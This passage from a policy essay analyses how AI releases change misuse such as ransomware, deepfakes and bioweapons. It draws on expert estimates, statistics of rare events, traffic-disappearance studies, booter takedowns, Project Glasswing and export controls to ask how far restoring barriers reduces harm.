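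Human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against a smaller firm. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates alone, discussed them with the others in an online workshop and then revised them. They disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, while a quantity such as the number of attackers has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

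The simulated experts showed a similar split between probabilities and quantities. Their probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound because the factors are multiplied together, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times as large. Close agreement on the chance of success therefore does little to narrow the range of damage estimates. The uncertain factors include the number of attackers and the number of attempts, the two that latent demand would change.

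The workshop did not settle whether a lack of technical skill is what limits the number of ransomware attackers. Many ransomware groups lend their software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the ransom. Some experts said the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is not technical. The group LockBit, for example, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. If these experts are right, even a model that wrote perfect attack code would add few affiliates. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code that is already public, especially in countries with weak policing. The reply was that victims take a threat more seriously when they recognise the group's name.

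The study also assumes that attackers can use all of an AI system's abilities, and it leaves out any new defences. Both choices raise the estimates. The method is also hard to apply to an attack that has never happened, because the baseline number of attackers is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any increase.

### No events in n years

A record with no events still gives some information. Suppose that a certain kind of attack happens at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in n years is

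e^(−λn)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. After n years without an attack, an analyst can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A decade without an attack gives an upper limit of 0.3 attacks a year, or roughly one every three years. Thirty years without one lowers the limit to one every ten years. Righetti put the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic at about 1 per cent if AI could coach people through the work. Showing that the true figure is lower would take 300 years without such an epidemic.

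The rule is even less useful for judging the effect of a release. Suppose nobody carried out a certain attack in the 30 years before a release or in the two years after it. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.1 attacks a year for the earlier period and 1.5 a year for the later one. If the release had raised the rate 15-fold, from one attack every 30 years to one every two years, there would still be a 14 per cent chance of seeing no attack in either period.

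These limits also depend on investigators recognising every attack. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too, because models improve every few months. A year with no known attacks is poor evidence about later years, when models are stronger.

### The estimate each harm allows

Sexual images are the nearest to a kind of misuse whose elasticity with respect to access could be estimated, because the acts are numerous and respond quickly to changes in access. An analyst with a platform's records could compare users who gained or lost a feature at different times, though the result would apply only to that platform.

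The available counts of cyberattacks support a range of elasticities. An analyst can calculate the elasticity under several assumed detection rates, as in the table above, and check whether it is negative under all of them. Comparing flaws that a model can exploit with flaws that it cannot would narrow the range. Attributing a share of the attacks to one release would also require evidence of which model the attackers used.

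Analysts need to estimate separately how much disinformation people produce and how it affects its audience. According to the title of a study of Change.org, AI changed outputs but not outcomes. Counting AI-made posts would similarly overstate the harm if few people read or believe them. Analysts can instead measure the effect per reader in experiments and multiply it by the number of readers.

For biological weapons, the record gives only a loose upper limit, so more precise estimates have to come from expert judgement. They are more useful if the experts judge separately how many people would try, their chance of success and the likely deaths. The results of a new laboratory trial could then replace the guess about success, and people could still challenge the guess about how many would try.

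## Putting barriers back: delay, restriction and recall

If a new road can produce trips, closing one should make some trips disappear, although people usually expect all the traffic to move to nearby streets. By the same reasoning, making AI misuse harder again should prevent some of it. Researchers have tested the first prediction on dozens of roads, and something close to the second on websites that sell cyberattacks.

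### Traffic that disappears

In the 1990s British authorities rejected many plans for bus lanes and pedestrian streets because they feared jams on neighbouring roads. In 1997 London Transport and the government commissioned a study of places where drivers had already lost road space. Cairns, Atkins and Goodwin, in *Disappearing traffic*, updated it in 2002 with more than 70 cases from eleven countries, including planned schemes, bridge repairs and earthquakes. They calculated the change in traffic as

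change = [(B + D) − (A + C)] / A

where A and B are the traffic on the altered road before and after, and C and D are the traffic on the alternative routes before and after. The result is a share of the traffic that used to take the altered road.

| Closed bridge | Vehicles it lost | Vehicles other routes gained | Share that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower Bridge, London, 1993 | 44,242 | 8,737 | 80% |
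| Lendal Bridge, York, 1978–79 | 16,290 | 13,700 | 16% |
| A bridge in Munich, 1988 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 0% |

Of the 62 results, 51 showed a fall in traffic and 11 a rise. The median change was a fall of 10.6 per cent. The mean was a fall of 21.9 per cent, but a few extreme cases raised it, such as Nuremberg, where a wider programme of measures removed more traffic than the closed square had carried.

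Cairns and colleagues attribute much of the variation to spare capacity. Drivers take other routes if these have room, and otherwise some catch a bus, share a car, combine errands or stay at home. Travelwest's *Impact of highway traffic capacity reductions* sums up the original study by saying that traffic disappears only to the extent that it needs to.

The effect can also fade or grow over time. Three months after Orpington High Street in London closed, traffic equal to 53 per cent of the street's former flow had disappeared, but after a year the area had slightly more traffic than before. In Cambridge, traffic did not change significantly in the year after either of two closures, but traffic across the river fell by 8 per cent over four years as the city kept adding restrictions.

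These figures may overstate the usual effect. Some drivers probably went around the area researchers were counting, and councils tended to carry out only their better-planned schemes. Even so, the median case suggests that a closure removes some trips and that most of the traffic takes another route.

### Closing the shops that sell attacks

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's connection with so much traffic that it stops working. A month's subscription costs about $10 to $20, and using it takes almost no skill. Many customers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game.

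*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, compared police actions with five years of attack records, most of them from decoy computers that attackers tried to use to amplify their traffic. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. Broader actions had longer-lasting effects. In October 2016, after a call from an FBI agent, the owner of the hacking site HackForums closed its booter market, and attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests, and attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek*, by Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), which examined traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, also found only a temporary reduction.

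Police in several countries then tried a larger campaign. In December 2022 they took down the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating, and in May 2023 they seized another 13 addresses. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that the first wave cut attacks by 20 to 40 per cent for about six weeks and the second had almost no effect. If attacks were otherwise spread evenly over the year, the first wave prevented between 2 and 5 per cent of a year's total.

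More than half of the booters seized in the first wave came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but the new addresses attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the Cambridge researchers, the two major booters that survived did not suddenly take over the market. Customers had probably scattered among smaller sites. After the HackForums closure, some had moved to a new forum, but it gathered only about 800 members before it also closed.

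The cheapest measure was an advertising campaign that cost a few thousand pounds and worked surprisingly well. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stayed level while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped. Many customers had thought they were breaking no law, so the adverts raised the punishment they expected without any change in the law. A similar warning would probably do less on the forums for sexual deepfakes, where many members already know the law and don't worry about it.

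Police also set up fake booters, partly to make customers wonder who was running the real ones. Collier and colleagues recommend targeting the people who maintain the servers, who may be hard to replace because the work takes some skill but is tedious and carries little status.

### Barriers around a file that cannot be recalled

Booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, often return within a day of a takedown, even though police can seize their servers and arrest their operators. An open-weight model is harder to remove because every downloaded copy works without the developer. A government that regrets a release can only raise other barriers to misuse.

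| Barrier | How someone could raise it after a release | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Companies that run the model check customers and block abuse | Anyone with a powerful enough computer |
| Computing power | Firms that rent out machines ask who is using them and why | Users of small or older models |
| Payment | Card companies refuse to serve sellers of attacks or nudify apps | Customers willing to use cryptocurrency |
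| Materials | DNA suppliers screen their orders | Offenders who need only a computer |
| Detection | Organisations watch their networks more closely | Attackers who work slowly and quietly |
| Punishment | Police pursue more offenders | Offenders in countries that will not cooperate |

Hosting matters most for large models such as GLM-5.3, which few people can run at home. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to stop misuse, and that governments should focus on them rather than on export controls. But this barrier will weaken if smaller models become able to do the same work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, which makes AI available on more kinds of device.

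Restricting payment has been tested on booters. When PayPal closed their accounts in 2017, their revenue fell significantly and they switched to cryptocurrency. The switch kept them in business, but a teenager with a bank card now also had to learn how to pay in cryptocurrency.

### When the wish remains

Fully restoring a barrier may not return misuse to its old level. Suppose 10,000 people want to make a kind of harmful image, but it is so difficult that only 1 per cent do. An app then makes it easy enough that 10 per cent do, and the app's popularity leads another 5,000 people to want to make such images.

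| | People with the wish | Share who act | Offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| While the app is available | 15,000 | 10% | 1,500 |
| After its removal | 15,000 | 1% | 150 |

Removing the app stops nine-tenths of the offenders, but that still leaves 50% more than there were before it appeared. The latent demand is blocked again, but more people are now looking for another way because of the demand the app generated. Some will also have learned where to find tools and how to use them, so the old barrier is lower for them.

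Some students in Beijing still wanted the tool after their free access ended, and paid to renew it. Vu and colleagues note that many booter operators started out as customers, so if a service survives for a few years, its customers can learn to run the ones that replace it. It is unknown how many users of Grok's editing feature still wanted to use it after X restricted it, because they could continue in private.

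Habits can fade too, and some of the 5,000 may lose interest once nobody around them is making such images. The gradual decline in Cambridge suggests that people adapt to restrictions over years, at least when they have a decent alternative. Less misuse should persist if a tool is removed early.

### What five months bought

A delay before a model's release is more valuable if nobody can recall the model afterwards. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which was meant to give defenders more time. About 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic announced in June that roughly 150 more would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The weights of GLM-5.3 came out about 20 weeks after the project began.

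Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, shows that the defenders, Anthropic and its partners, took less than seven weeks to find the more than 10,000 serious flaws mentioned earlier. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic said that many of the reports were recent and that its count probably missed some fixes.

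Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its data. In September Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger on behalf of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Under a tenth of the 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Maintainers also rated many flaws as less serious than Claude had.

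Those numbers understate what the delay achieved. The total includes minor and unconfirmed findings. It also seems to cover only Anthropic's scan of open-source projects, which had already produced 23,019 findings in May, so it would leave out repairs that companies such as Mozilla made to their own products. The security company Brinqa counts 966 flaws that Microsoft patched in September, up from about 84 a month at the start of the year. Attackers were known to be exploiting only two of them when the patches came out.

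The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders can repair flaws. Suppose they know of 10,000 serious flaws and have 20 weeks before attackers get the tool. If they repair 400 a week, 2,000 will remain. If they repair 40 a week, 9,200 will remain, and another month would remove only about 160 more. Finding flaws faster does not help the second group, because it lacks people to check and repair them. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 would have been long enough for one average repair.

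Disclosure rules can also use up much of a head start. By convention, researchers keep a new flaw secret for up to 90 days so that the software's maker can fix it. Any flaw that defenders found after 30 May could still have been within that period when GLM-5.3 became available. Other people with good tools can also find a flaw while it is secret. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic told them about it.

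### The case for wide access

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that holding models back makes people less safe, because defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing hardware. Defenders also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before anyone else sees it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation they choose, so they have less to gain from AI.

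Saxe also thinks that restriction cannot work for long. Open models are only a few months behind the best hosted ones, and halting their spread would require the United States and China to cooperate more closely than they have on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. Saxe would therefore make the best hosted models widely available, while monitoring their use and responding quickly to abuse. Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open models, so that Chinese-controlled models don't end up running commands on the West's servers. Saxe accepts that this would make attackers more capable where no one can monitor them, but considers dependence on China the greater danger.

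The argument is stronger for hosted models than for open ones. Monitoring gives defenders an advantage only while the model stays on the developer's computers, and Saxe's case for open release rests on comparing two risks that nobody has measured. Saxe also noted that no sudden crisis had occurred, but the essay appeared on 1 July, before attacks rose in September. Some of those attackers used resold access to hosted models, which Saxe had expected them to avoid. However, Saxe's main advice to defenders is to fix basics such as exposed administrator pages and missing two-factor authentication, which fits the NCSC's view of the autumn attacks.

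Having more defenders than attackers helps only if the defenders work where they are needed. Murphy and Stone distinguish companies such as Google, which use AI to search for flaws before releasing software, from "trailing-edge organizations" that run old programs and barely staff their security teams. In the British survey they cite, only 19 per cent of businesses had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. A trailing-edge firm gains little from access to a better model, because lack of access was not what limited its security. Customers also bear some of the harm when their data leaks, so the firm has less reason to spend more on security.

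Murphy and Stone draw on earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe that helps reconcile the two positions. When both sides invest little, extra investment tends to favour attackers, because a flaw an attacker finds is probably one the defender has missed. When both invest heavily, extra investment tends to favour defenders, who can eventually find nearly every flaw in a program that doesn't change. So wide access could make Google safer and a small hospital less safe at the same time. But the hospital would benefit from Google's repairs if it used Google's software and installed the updates.

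### What export controls can reach

Governments have also used export controls to restrict access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a 12 June order from the US Commerce Department to Anthropic. The order required a licence before any foreign person, even one living in the United States, could access Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

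The order shows how much power a government has over a hosted model. Four days later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which no American licence covered. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

An American rule could stop an American company from publishing weights, limit the chips a foreign developer can buy to train its next model, or restrict American companies that host a foreign model. It could not recall copies that people have already downloaded. The legal publication Lawfare reported that by September there were proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that the treasury secretary had said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions.

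Export controls on American open models would also do little about misuse within the United States, according to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal. They would not cover a person who downloads an American model in Chicago and uses it to attack a firm there. The article adds that the controls would force developers to check who their users are, which defeats the purpose of open release. Another Just Security article, from August, argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when open models and the people who adapt them are spread around the world. As with Anthropic's head start, that time helps only as far as defenders use it to make repairs.

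### When a small barrier is enough

A small barrier works best on people who barely want to act. In the earlier invented example, a release lowered the barrier to a misuse from 10,000 units to 1,000. Adding back 100 units would reduce the number of casual offenders by about 12 per cent and determined ones by about 1 per cent. Removing nudify apps from app stores might therefore stop a fair number of pupils from using them, especially if it happened before the apps became a craze at their school.

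This assumes that people can't avoid the extra 100 units by switching to an equally good tool, as drivers in Munich switched to other bridges. A restriction is likely to achieve very little if it covers one app among dozens, but it may achieve a lot if it covers most of the easy options. Someone also has to maintain the restriction, as the British police found when their adverts ended.

A barrier is harder to avoid when it restricts a step that every offender must take. If better screening of orders cuts biological attackers' chance of obtaining the necessary material from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, half of the attacks that would have succeeded will fail. This holds however good the attackers' AI model is, unless it helps them get the material another way.

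Several modest barriers together may deter a determined offender even if each would fail alone. The stranger abroad who wants a $5,000 ransom faces a total cost of $2,200 after the release, including $2,000 of expected punishment. Doubling his chance of conviction would raise the total to about $4,200. Better security that cut his chance of success to 80 per cent would lower his expected ransom to $4,000. He would still attack if only one of these changes were made, but with both he would expect to lose $200 and would leave the firm alone.
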